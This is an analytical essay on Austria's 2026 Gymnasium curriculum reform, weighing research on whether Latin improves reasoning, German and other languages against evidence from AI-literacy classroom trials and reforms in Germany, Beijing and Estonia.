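The case for Latin is less convincing as an argument about citizenship. By the ÖVP's figures, 4 or 5 percent of pupils learn Latin, so Austrian democracy was already working without most citizens being able to read it before anyone proposed cutting the hours.

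### Whether Latin trains the mind

In his motion, Brückl calls Latin a highly effective means of training formal thinking. He argues that its complex sentences require precise analysis and a methodical approach, and that practice with them builds logical thinking and intellectual discipline. The classics professors describe Latin as preparation for problem-solving. Even Felix Eypeltauer, who speaks for NEOS in Upper Austria, wrote for the party that "of course" Latin trains the mind. Both sides therefore accept that Latin trains the mind, although this is the claim about Latin with the least evidence.

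The idea that studying one subject trains the mind for others is older than the Gymnasium. Vereeck and colleagues trace it to Plato, who believed that a mind well trained in mathematics could solve any problem. From the Renaissance on, Latin and Greek took over that role. Modern psychologists distinguish near transfer, between similar tasks such as Latin and German grammar, from far transfer, between dissimilar ones such as Latin grammar and logical puzzles. Near transfer is fairly common, but psychologists still disagree about whether far transfer happens at all.

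The main reason to doubt that Latin helps students in other subjects comes from the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who argued in 1901 that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two require the same knowledge. Latin and mathematics share little, so Latin should do little for mathematics. According to *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin* (Haag and Stern, 2003), Thorndike reported in 1923 that students who had learned Latin at school did no better in science and mathematics than those who had not. Judging by its title, the article Haag and Stern cite for this is about first-year Latin and reading English, so they may have cited the wrong paper.

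An earlier study by Haag and Stern is better evidence. They followed 208 pupils at ten Gymnasien in and around Nuremberg, in a part of Germany where about a third of Gymnasium pupils learned Latin as their first foreign language. Of the 208, 115 started with Latin in grade 5 and 93 with English. Before the lessons began, the two groups did not differ in intelligence or in their marks for German and mathematics. This matters because clever children often choose Latin, and people then credit Latin for how well they do.

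After two years the groups still did not differ in intelligence or mathematics. Of the pupils who had started with English, 67 then chose Latin as their second language and 26 chose French. At the end of grade 8, Haag and Stern compared pupils who had four years of Latin, two years or none, and found no significant differences in deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning or text comprehension.

The study could have missed a small benefit. With only 26 pupils in the group without Latin, a standard calculation gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for one school subject. The comparison after two years was more sensitive because all 93 pupils in the English group were still without Latin, but the difference would still have to be about 0.4 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The study is therefore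 good evidence against the large effect on reasoning that Brückl claims, but weak evidence against a small one.

A larger and more recent study, *Is studying latin associated with (Non–)linguistic cognitive transfer?* (Hauspie, Duyck and colleagues, 2024), points the same way. It used data from 1,731 secondary school pupils in three grades. Latin pupils were already ahead in their first year, with higher intelligence scores, better command of their native language and more awareness of how language works. The gap was larger in the second year but smaller in the last year of school. Only vocabulary showed a trend consistent with a benefit from Latin.

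If Latin steadily improved pupils' thinking, the gap between Latin pupils and others should have been widest in the last grade studied, but it was not. The gap should also have widened if weaker pupils dropped Latin along the way, even if Latin did not improve thinking. The result counts against the idea that Latin trains the mind, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers compared different pupils in each grade and weaker pupils may have left the comparison group too. They call for studies that follow the same pupils over time.

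Many of the same researchers also studied university results in *Does Studying Latin in Secondary Education Predict Study Achievement* (Hauspie, Schelfhout and colleagues, 2024), which used data on 1,898 students. Those who had studied Latin at school did better on average, especially outside science and technology. After accounting for 21 other student characteristics, including abilities, attitudes and background, the researchers found that Latin still helped to predict results in 42 percent of the degree programmes, but it improved the predictions substantially only in language programmes.

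A Latin teacher can fairly cite this result to a future linguist, but it gives a future engineer very little reason to take the subject. It also doesn't show that Latin caused the better marks, since teenagers who enjoy Latin grammar may do well in linguistics anyway.

The debate over far transfer is unfinished. Vereeck and colleagues report that a large review of research on cognitive training confirmed near transfer from memory exercises to other memory tasks, but could not confirm far transfer. After correcting for placebo effects and unpublished failures, two of the reviewers later put the true effect of far transfer at zero. But 48 scientists argued that researchers had used such different methods that their results were hard to compare. Vereeck and colleagues are open to the possibility that Latin has such benefits, but they describe the claim as a traditional defence that nobody has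 yet proved.

### German grammar and vocabulary

The evidence that Latin improves pupils' German is stronger. In Nuremberg, the pupils with four years of Latin were better than both other groups at finding grammar mistakes in a German text and at combining short sentences into complex ones.

Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would predict this. "Canis hominem mordet" means that the dog bites the man, and "canem homo mordet" that the man bites the dog. The word order is the same, and only the endings show who is biting whom. German also marks subject and object, mostly on the articles, so a pupil who has spent years checking Latin endings has practised something useful for German.

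However, the Nuremberg pupils made these gains between grades 5 and 8, while the Austrian reform cuts lessons between grades 9 and 12. A pupil who starts Latin in class 3 (grade 7) will keep every lesson in grades 7 and 8. Haag and Stern did not study whether the eleventh and twelfth weekly hours of upper-level Latin improve a 17-year-old's German. They also did not compare Latin with the obvious alternative of spending the same time on German grammar.

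The evidence on vocabulary comes mostly from English-speaking children. Haag and Stern describe American studies from the 1970s in which several thousand pupils, mostly in grades 4 to 6, had 20 minutes of Latin a day for a year. Their largest gains were in English vocabulary and other English skills. In another experiment, university students spent eight hours over six weeks learning to recognise Latin and Greek roots in English words, and their vocabulary scores rose by almost half a standard deviation.

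The control groups in both studies had no language lessons, so French might have worked just as well. The second experiment is also a strange argument for twelve weekly hours of Latin, because its students improved after eight hours in total. A school that mainly wanted pupils to understand words like "subtrahieren" could teach a list of Latin roots in German lessons.

The case might be stronger for pupils who learned German as a second language. Everyone in a beginners' Latin class is new to the language, and the teacher explains in German how sentences work. Pupils who speak Turkish or Serbian at home may never have heard this explained so explicitly. In a city like Vienna, this could be a very good reason to offer Latin. The idea is plausible, but Haag and Stern's summary of the Nuremberg study gives no separate results for such pupils, and their later experiment included only native speakers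 of German.

### Latin as a bridge to other languages

The classics professors also call Latin a bridge language that makes modern languages easier to learn. Haag and Stern tested this claim with Spanish, one of the languages Latin should help with most.

The participants were 50 women taking a beginners' course in Spanish at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. All were native German speakers with English as their first foreign language. Half had learned Latin at school as their second foreign language and half French, both for between five and six years on average. The two groups were similar in verbal intelligence, interest in Spanish and time spent on homework. After 15 weekly two-hour lessons, the women translated a 150-word German text into Spanish. The teacher who classified their grammar errors did not know which of the two languages each woman had learned.

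| Average errors per student | French group | Latin group |
|---|---|---|
| Missing preposition, place ("cerca la estación") | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Missing preposition, quantity ("un litro leche") | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Missing preposition, genitive ("tráfico problemas") | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Missing auxiliary verb ("tenido" for "hemos tenido") | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Other grammar errors | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| All grammar errors | 4.04 | 5.88 |

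The Latin group made nearly 50% more grammar errors than the French group. Four kinds of omission, which no one in the French group made, account for most of the difference. French and Spanish both need a preposition in "a litre *of* milk", while Latin shows the relationship with the noun's ending. The Latin group also made more vocabulary errors, 3.72 compared with 2.88, but that difference could be due to chance.

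Haag and Stern conclude that Latin may interfere with learning Spanish. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no group with neither Latin nor French. Students who knew only English might have left out even more prepositions than the Latin students. The experiment does show that French was the better preparation, though only in a small group of students who had chosen their own school languages. That comparison is the relevant one for pupils at a Realgymnasium, who have to choose between Latin and a modern language. A pupil who wants to speak Spanish one day should probably take French, or Spanish if the school offers it.

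### Latin and the understanding of AI

Some opponents say that a minister who wants pupils to understand AI should want more Latin. Brückl (2026) told the National Council in February that Latin was the "operating system" of European intellectual history, and that anyone who wants to understand or question AI needs the analytical depth it provides. Büttner and colleagues make the narrower claim that only people who have studied how language works, and who can uncover rhetorical strategies and hidden leanings in a text, will use large language models with confidence and awareness.

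Brückl's version relies on far transfer and has all of its problems. To understand how a junk-mail filter learns from examples, students have to calculate averages and compare distances. These tasks have a lot in common with mathematics and almost nothing with Latin grammar. In the July debate in the Nationalrat (2026), Brückl's party colleague Wendelin Mölzer made a similar point when he called mathematics the most important subject for understanding AI.

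The professors have a better argument. Pupils who are used to asking what an author wants the reader to believe can ask the same about a chatbot's answer, and the two tasks are similar enough that some of the skill probably transfers. But the professors' "only" goes much too far, because pupils also analyse rhetoric in German lessons, and in French lessons if their French is good enough. Neither Haag and Stern nor Hauspie and colleagues tested whether Latin pupils are better at spotting a slanted or invented answer. A researcher could test this with little more than a few chatbot texts and two classes of similar ability.

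Even if Latin pupils did turn out to be better at judging media and AI, the relevant comparison is with pupils who spend 70 lessons directly on that skill. By Thorndike and Woodworth's reasoning, people usually learn a skill best by practising it, so Latin would have to be unusually effective to do better than those lessons.

The professors called it urgently necessary to strengthen teaching on AI and democracy, but they wanted this to happen within the existing subjects, with proper training for teachers, so that pupils could see the practical relevance. Eypeltauer took a similar position three weeks later, though neither side seemed to notice the similarity. He wrote that the reform was not about a separate AI subject and that pupils should reflect on AI in all subjects.

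Wiederkehr replied to the idea in July while defending Media and Democracy. He told deputies that if something is everyone's job and nobody takes it on, it doesn't get done. The professors asked for teacher training to address this problem.

### French, Italian and level B1

More than 320 academics and language teachers warned in their open letter that losing two weekly hours of the second modern language would put level B1 at risk. According to a newspaper article that Brückl quotes in his parliamentary question, they also argue that English gives only unsatisfactory access to many cultures, and they mention South America as a region of growing economic importance for Austria. They also cite surveys in which most pupils want to learn more than one foreign language.

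None of this depends on transfer either. Fewer French lessons will presumably mean that pupils learn less French, but the signatories would need to show that many pupils would end up below B1 as a result, and the article reports no evidence of that.

The Bildungsministerium (2026) bases its assurance that standards will stay the same on the unchanged minimum of ten hours. In its July answer, it dismissed the statistic about how few Austrians learn two foreign languages because such a structural criterion does not show how well pupils speak them. That is true, but a minimum number of hours in a curriculum is also a structural criterion, so it is no better as evidence of standards. When Brückl asked whether the ministry had looked for ways to add the new subjects without reducing languages, it replied that it had examined various models but named none.

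Research on Latin does not show what a cut from 12 weekly hours to 10, or to 8, does to a pupil's Latin or French. Hauspie and colleagues compared pupils with and without Latin. In Nuremberg, Haag and Stern compared pupils with four, two and no years of Latin, and those with four were better at German grammar. The researchers measured German and reasoning, not how much Latin the pupils knew. The two-year difference between their groups is also larger than either cut. A drop to 10 hours loses the equivalent of two thirds of a school year at the old pace, and a drop to 8 would have lost one and a third years. In the Spanish experiment, students who had learned French or Latin for longer did not make measurably fewer errors, but most had studied for similar periods.

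In his motion, Brückl cites two scientific articles for the claim that learning foreign languages strengthens mental flexibility and problem-solving. He says this applies to Latin in particular, but cites no article on Latin. If the general claim is right, a pupil could get the same benefit from learning Italian, and could also use it in everyday conversation.

For some pupils, the second language is part of their family's identity. Burgenland, in eastern Austria, has Croatian and Hungarian minorities with a constitutional right to learn their languages at school. According to a paper of Burgenland's provincial parliament, the Landtag, cutting these lessons by one third would massively affect the future of both languages. One third was the January figure for Latin, and if the final decree treats Croatian like any other second modern language, the default cut will be smaller and schools will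 be able to avoid it. But the argument deserves more attention than it got in Vienna. Adults can learn French at evening classes, whereas a small language depends on each generation learning it properly from the last. The ministry could exempt Croatian and Hungarian at very little cost.

### The defence of the cut

Wiederkehr told deputies in July that he was strengthening humanistic education. He argued that humanism means adapting education to what people need to lead a self-determined life, and that AI and social media now shape that life. Eypeltauer, who learned Latin at school and used it when he studied law, wrote that humanistic education is more than an "account of hours". He also pointed out that Gymnasium pupils would still have more Latin than informatics, AI and media education combined. This is true under both the January plan, with eight weekly hours of Latin compared with five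 for the other subjects, and the July default, with ten compared with five.

His press release was less reliable on the size of the cut. In a list of clarifications meant to dispel myths, he described a reduction from four lessons a week to three. The upper-level figures were three and two, so the cut was a third rather than a quarter.

Wiederkehr had made the claim about humanism in the newspaper Der Standard in early February. In response, Linke (2026), in *Humankapital = Humanitas?*, accused him of using humanist language to disguise the neoliberal idea that schools should supply marketable skills. Linke thought the slogan "AI instead of Latin" served the minister's image, since hardly anyone mentioned that other languages were also under pressure. He also asked which types of school the participants in the ministry's large survey came from, since the reform concerns only one type.

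The question about the survey is a good one. The charge of neoliberalism fits the reform less well, because half of the new subject Media and Democracy is civic education, which does little to raise anyone's earnings. Still, Wiederkehr's definition of "humanistic" is so wide that almost any useful subject would meet it. He can use it to justify adding AI, but not to justify taking the time from Latin in particular.

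In July Martina von Künsberg Sarre of NEOS reminded deputies that people had argued fiercely when schools cut back ancient Greek, and again over whether schools needed informatics at all. She added that nobody today would say they don't need informatics. These examples show that a curriculum can change without disaster and that defenders of the old one are sometimes wrong, but they don't show that its defenders are wrong this time. An equally selective list could include educational fashions that schools adopted with enthusiasm and later dropped.

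Herbert Weiss of the teachers' union asked in Gymnasium which subject would be next if schools cut Latin and other languages today. He called it education policy by the domino principle. This is a weak prediction, because the coalition halved the cut within months. But Latin does have fewer protections than it used to. The rectors want to remove most of the university Latin requirements, and the subject has already lost two hours, which could make it easier for the next minister to take more.

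When Christine Haberlander, the deputy governor of Upper Austria, called for schools to strengthen Latin, languages and digital skills all at once, Eypeltauer replied that anyone who wants more must say where the time will come from. By July his own party had changed its position, and Künsberg Sarre was telling deputies that the reform was a case of "both", not "either-or". The professors proposed teaching the new content within existing subjects, which takes time from those subjects without appearing in any timetable. Weiss wanted additional lessons, which the state would have to pay for. In his motion, Brückl calls AI an important topic for the future and demands that Latin and the second modern language keep all their hours, but he does not name any lessons to cut.

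## What is known about teaching AI in schools

Austria's education ministry wants AHS pupils to understand how AI works, judge its output and use it responsibly. The 35 extra informatics lessons meant for AI last 50 minutes each, or about 29 hours in total. Researchers have seen pupils use chatbots differently after only two hours of teaching, but know much less about whether such changes last.

### A two-hour workshop in France

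One of the few controlled classroom experiments took place at a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The pupils were in grades 8 and 9, so most were slightly younger than Austrian pupils in class 5. Those who attended learned how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then practised improving requests and checking answers on topics unrelated to the later test.

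Two days later both groups solved six science problems with the help of a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, the request a user types in. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils. They could use the prompt or write their own, and ask follow-up questions, before answering in their own words.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
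| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for the final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest effect was that the workshop pupils asked follow-up questions twice as often. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot had answered correctly. The small difference for complete prompts could be due to chance.

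The gain in the final score was only about one point out of 20, or 0.3 standard deviations. Both groups earned little more than half of the points even with a chatbot, which suggests that access to AI does not make school knowledge unnecessary.

The study has some weaknesses. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues plausibly blame end-of-year scheduling, but the missing scores would have inflated the results if those pupils were mostly weak or uninterested. Two days is also a very short time, and the researchers warn against reading their results as durable learning.

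### Suspicion without judgement

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a less encouraging trial from the University of Tartu in Estonia. Puppart and Aru randomly divided pupils in their last year of school into two groups, one of which read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

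Pupils adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1 percent of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, pupils who had read it were more likely to ignore correct advice.

This is a bad result for the text, because general distrust is not much use. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 95 of them right, and a suspicious pupil rejects 20 at random. On average, the pupil avoids one mistake and rejects 19 correct answers. To pick out the wrong answers, a pupil usually needs some knowledge of the subject or a way of checking.

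The French pupils may have done better because they practised on real answers, while the Estonian pupils only read about the problem. The two studies also differ in the pupils' age, the tasks and the way the researchers formed the groups, so comparing them can't prove that practice made the difference, though Austrian teachers could reasonably use that as a working assumption. Teachers should also give pupils plenty of correct answers to check, because pupils who only see a chatbot fail in class will learn to distrust it and then find at home that it is usually right.

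### Large averages and self-ratings

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report much more favorable results. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combines 57 results from 16 articles on AI classes at schools. The average effect is 0.89 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.24. If the comparison is with pupils who had no AI classes, an effect of that size would put the average pupil who took the classes ahead of about 81 percent of those who did not. An earlier analysis of 64 South Korean studies from 2019 to 2023, *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, found almost the same average effect, 0.90.

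Effects this large are rare in education, and this one is about three times the gain in final scores at the French school. The classes may have been longer and better. But "AI literacy" can also mean very different things from one study to another. Pupils who have just had a lesson on training data will do well on questions about training data, and will probably also rate their own knowledge of AI higher. The average is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 57 results came from tests and how many from self-ratings.

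The 2026 meta-analysis found no clear pattern by school level, year or type of publication, and concludes in its abstract that AI classes have consistently positive effects in different contexts. That conclusion is too strong, because dividing sixteen articles into several groups leaves only a few in each, so the analysis could easily have missed real differences.

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), a study of one-off workshops, illustrates the problem with self-ratings. Pupils in years 7 to 10 at three government schools in New South Wales rated their own knowledge and confidence, 205 of them before the workshop and 163 afterwards. The ratings are a good measure of what pupils think they know, but the missing 42 may have been the least interested, and feeling more confident with AI is not obviously good if the confidence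 is misplaced.

Clerc and colleagues compared pupils' questionnaire answers with their test scores. Pupils' self-reported attitudes to AI and understanding of it had almost no correlation with how well they solved the problems (r = 0.01). A questionnaire about general thinking habits predicted their performance no better. One of the questionnaires had not been formally validated for this age group, so a better one might predict more. Still, a school that wants to know whether its AI lessons work should give pupils a task and watch what they do.

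The French and Australian researchers measured only short-term effects, and the two meta-analyses report averages that don't separate short-term from lasting gains. So there is decent evidence that teaching can change how pupils use a chatbot in the short term, but almost no evidence on whether the change lasts. Austria's timetable of one lesson a week over several years has an advantage here, because people remember more when they spread practice out. A teacher could repeat the French exercise each year with new problems and whatever chatbot pupils are then using.

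### A subject, a part of informatics, or everyone's job

A separate AI subject would have its own teacher and mark, like Media and Democracy. But it would have to repeat much of informatics, and it would have been very small because Austria had only 35 lessons to allocate.

The case for informatics comes from people who teach it. *Was alle über Künstliche Intelligenz wissen sollen* (Losch, Jaschke and colleagues, 2025) builds on a position paper by the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computing society. It argues that pupils should learn how any digital system works, how it affects people and how to use it. They need to learn how it works before they discuss its effects, the paper argues, because a debate about the effects of AI stays superficial when nobody taking part knows how AI works.

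Losch and colleagues describe several ways to teach the technical part of AI. Pupils can start without a computer, for example with a junk-mail exercise on squared paper. They can then train a simple model with a ready-made tool that hides the workings, change the training data to see what happens, and finally program a learning method. The researchers say that schools do not yet have long experience with such lessons and that research on them is only beginning. They add that informatics teachers may find the social questions AI raises difficult.

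The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA tests, and the European Commission prefer to involve every subject. Their final framework for AI literacy, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), replaces the draft of May 2025. It is not binding. It covers primary and secondary schools and divides AI literacy into four areas:

- Engaging with AI: recognising where it plays a part in daily life and thinking critically about it. The other areas build on this one.
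- Creating with AI, while people keep control of the work.
- Managing AI: deciding which parts of a task to give to it and which to do oneself.
- Shaping AI: improving systems so that they reflect human values.

The framework distinguishes AI literacy from operating AI tools, which pupils already do often. It cites a 2025 survey by Google and the agency Livity in which 88 percent of Europeans aged 13 to 15, and 96 percent of those aged 16 to 18, used AI tools for learning and creative tasks at least a few times a week. Google sells such tools and has an interest in high numbers, but even if the true figures are much lower, pupils are using AI in every subject, whether or not the teacher mentions it.

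None of the experiments compared the three forms of organisation, so the choice between them rests on argument. A strong argument for sharing the work among teachers of different subjects is that judging an answer takes knowledge of its topic. If a chatbot invents a treaty, an informatics teacher can explain why, but a history teacher is much more likely to notice. The problems in the French experiment were also about a school subject, science.

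Austria has chosen to teach AI in informatics and include digital themes in all the other curricula. This looks right on present evidence, provided teachers of the other subjects take part. Giving pupils two hours of practice, about as much as the French pupils had, would be a modest request of a physics or history teacher, while explaining how a model learns would be a much bigger one.

### What should still be true in 2030

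A curriculum can remain in use for many years. In August 2027, upper secondary schools in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, will start using a new informatics curriculum, the Ministerium für Schule und Bildung NRW's *Kernlehrplan für die Sekundarstufe II Gymnasium / Gesamtschule in Nordrhein-Westfalen Informatik*. It replaces one from September 2013, which is four years older than the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. If the Austrian curriculum lasts as long, teachers will still be using it in 2041.

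Losch and colleagues have a good test for what to include, which is whether an idea will help pupils in 20, 30 or 40 years. They reject "prompt engineering" (wording requests to an AI) as mere knowledge of a product, or even of one version of it. They also reject some technical detail, such as how a perceptron (an early and very simple neural network) works, because it doesn't help anyone make sense of the AI they meet in daily life. But the idea that a computer can find patterns in examples and apply them to new cases has been part of AI since the beginning, and it explains a great deal.

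Applied to the topics that the Austrian ministry and others have named, the test gives roughly the following result.

| Topic | Should hold in 2030 | Depends on the tools of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | Models learn from examples, and poor examples lead to poor results | Names, sizes and prices of particular models |
| Prompts | A helper needs to know the task and its context | Special wordings that improve answers |
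| Checking answers | Compare with an independent source, test a calculation | Typical mistakes of current chatbots |
| Manipulated media | Find the original and ask who published it | Visible flaws in generated pictures |
| Data protection | Ask who receives the data and what they may do with it | Settings in a particular app |
| Limits | Test a system on the task in question before relying on it | Lists of things that AI cannot do |

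The last row is probably the riskiest for a textbook author. Even Losch and colleagues, who are careful about fashions, repeat a common definition of AI as the part of informatics that deals with problems people can still solve better than computers. They finished their article in November 2024, and by the end of 2026 that definition excludes much of what people call AI. A pupil who learns in class 5 that AI can't do something, then sees it do that in class 7, will have reason to doubt the rest of the course.

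Some material may become only partly outdated. The French pupils practised noticing when a prompt lacked information, and most of them used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. A better system may prompt pupils for the missing information or infer it correctly, so they would need this skill less often. But they will still have to know what they want and recognise when they haven't got it, as they would when asking a librarian for help.

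Pupils still need some teaching that will go out of date. A 14-year-old who is telling a chatbot about problems at home needs advice about that app now. It is better to put the lasting ideas in the decree and the rest in teaching materials, which the ministry can replace every year without changing the curriculum. The draft on AI seems to do this by tying AI to the central concepts of informatics.

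### Germany

Germany's 16 states run their own schools, but their education ministers agree on common frameworks. In October 2026 the ministers added AI to their framework for education in a digital world. Pupils should understand AI, use it purposefully and creatively, check its results and weigh its risks, according to the ministers' press release, published on bildungsklick as *Was Schüler:innen im Umgang mit KI können sollen*. The new content includes bias, deepfakes, data protection and disclosing which parts of a text or picture come from AI.

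News4teachers' *Pflichtaufgabe für Schulen* (2026) called teaching AI a compulsory task for schools in its headline. Germany's ministers added AI to each of the framework's six existing areas of competence. This spreads AI across subjects and, on paper, takes lessons from none of them, which explains why Germany had no argument like Austria's about Latin. The states still have to write the competences into their curricula, and teachers have to find time for them in their existing lessons.

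The practical support for teachers promised in the press release was still in development. Four days after the release, Pölert (2026), a teacher, published *KI-Update der KMK*, which has an overview of the changes and materials for training colleagues.

German states also teach AI in informatics. Losch and colleagues list Saxony, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia among those that had already added it to their informatics curricula when they wrote their article. North Rhine-Westphalia's new upper secondary curriculum builds on compulsory informatics in the lower grades. It focuses on "fundamental and therefore lasting" ideas, and pupils analyse, model and program systems themselves. The state's education ministry also wants them to think critically about generative AI.

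Informatics is an elective at this level in North Rhine-Westphalia, and a basic course normally has three lessons a week. Pupils who take it for all three years have nine weekly hours when the years are added together, while those who choose other subjects have none. The Austrian draft requires three weekly hours for every AHS pupil, which Bloem, the Graz professor, considers far too few.

The reforms in Austria and North Rhine-Westphalia start within a month of each other, both with the first year of the upper level. North Rhine-Westphalia issued its decree on 7 August 2026, almost a year ahead, with new curricula for more than 30 subjects, including Latin. Austrian schools were still waiting for their decree in the autumn. A reform of this size can therefore be ready that early, although the German ministry did not have to negotiate over two new subjects.

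### Beijing

People who think Europe is falling behind usually point to China. The best-known requirement there is in Beijing, where the city's education commission announced in March 2025 that all primary and secondary pupils would have at least eight AI lessons a year, starting that September. Schools may teach them as a separate course or within subjects such as information technology and science.

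Beijing's minimum of eight AI lessons a year adds up to 32 over four years, almost the same number as Austria's extra hour of informatics. But children in Beijing start at six and will have had at least 96 AI lessons after twelve years. Austrian pupils who leave the AHS after class 4 will have learned only as much about AI as their Digitale Grundbildung teachers chose to include.

The city let schools decide how to fit the lessons in. Eight a year is less than one every four weeks, so a school can take them from information technology without provoking public protest. But with so few lessons, pupils may forget much of one before the next. The programme is only in its second school year, so it is early to expect evidence of what they have learned.

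### Estonia

Estonia's national programme, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), gives upper secondary schools an AI learning application and trains their teachers. The programme, a partnership between the state and private companies, started in September 2025. Pupils use AI within their existing subjects, so the programme needs no weekly hours of its own and takes none from other subjects.

Estonia's programme reached vocational schools a year later. Its head, Ivo Visak, told the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht that he knew of no vocational school that did not want to join (*Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026). Some school heads had been half-seriously angry with him for starting without them.

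According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), 90 percent of Estonian upper secondary pupils had used AI for learning by early 2024, before the programme began, while 47 percent of teachers had never used it at work ten months later. In spring 2026, a survey of almost 800 teachers in the programme found that 95 percent had used it. Teachers who join an AI programme are not typical, and most other teachers probably started using AI in those years too, but the gap between pupils and teachers has clearly become much smaller.

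Schools have moved at very different speeds. *Tehisaru* (2026), published in Õpetajate Leht, describes visits to five schools between February and April by a participant in the pupils' part of the programme, who interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers. The participant was most surprised by how much the schools differed. At some, people could not even create an account or change a password. Five schools are a small sample, but a national average would hide such differences, and Austria's freedom over timetables could produce them too.

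Pupils wanted clearer rules. The programme held discussions with 950 of them at 18 schools, and they most often said that AI can't replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). Wiederkehr's new AI strategy has no binding rules, so it probably would not have satisfied them.

All of these results are about use and opinions, so they don't show whether pupils learn more, or judge AI better, than they would have without AI Leap. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics independently examined the programme's risks, including its use of data and its technology partners, while schools were still introducing it.

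The table compares Austria with the other three countries, and Germany has one row for the common framework and one for North Rhine-Westphalia.

| | Compulsory? | Hours | Form | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, AHS upper level (draft) | Yes | Three weekly hours of informatics, including AI | Part of informatics, with digital themes in all subjects | By default, Latin or the second modern language, and electives |
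| Germany, common framework | Yes, through the states | None of its own | All subjects | No subject on paper |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, upper level | No, pupils choose informatics | Normally three lessons a week in a basic course | Part of informatics | Other subjects the pupil could have chosen |
| Beijing | Yes | At least eight lessons a year | Separate or integrated, as the school decides | Left to schools |
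| Estonia, AI Leap | Schools join the programme | None of its own | AI tools within existing subjects | No subject |

Of these countries, only Austria took a fixed number of hours from named subjects, which is why its debate was the most heated. Because the hours are fixed, Austrian parents can also check whether schools provide the time for informatics. In Germany and Estonia, AI is part of every subject, and how much pupils are taught about it depends on their teachers.

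### PISA 2029

International test results will arrive before the ministry's evaluation in 2032. PISA, which compares 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, will test "Media and AI Literacy" for the first time in 2029. The test draws partly on the OECD and European Union framework, which PISA's governing board approved for the OECD on 8 April 2026. The OECD plans to have pupils work in a simulated online environment with search, social media and AI tools. This format is much closer to the French experiment than to a questionnaire, and the combination of media and AI matches Austria's two new subjects quite well.

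The timing is lucky because, if Austria takes part in this section and tests in spring, as it usually does, most AHS pupils in the sample will be in class 6 and will have had almost two years of the new curriculum. But they will also be the reform's first year group, so they will probably have had incomplete textbooks and partly trained teachers.

PISA will not be a good measure of whether the reform worked. Austria will have no earlier AI score for comparison, and AHS pupils would probably do better than most others even without AI lessons, because the schools select them. The ministry could learn more from the test by asking the pupils who take it which lessons on AI and media they have had. Schools will differ a great deal in this, and comparing similar AHS would be more informative than Austria's ranking.
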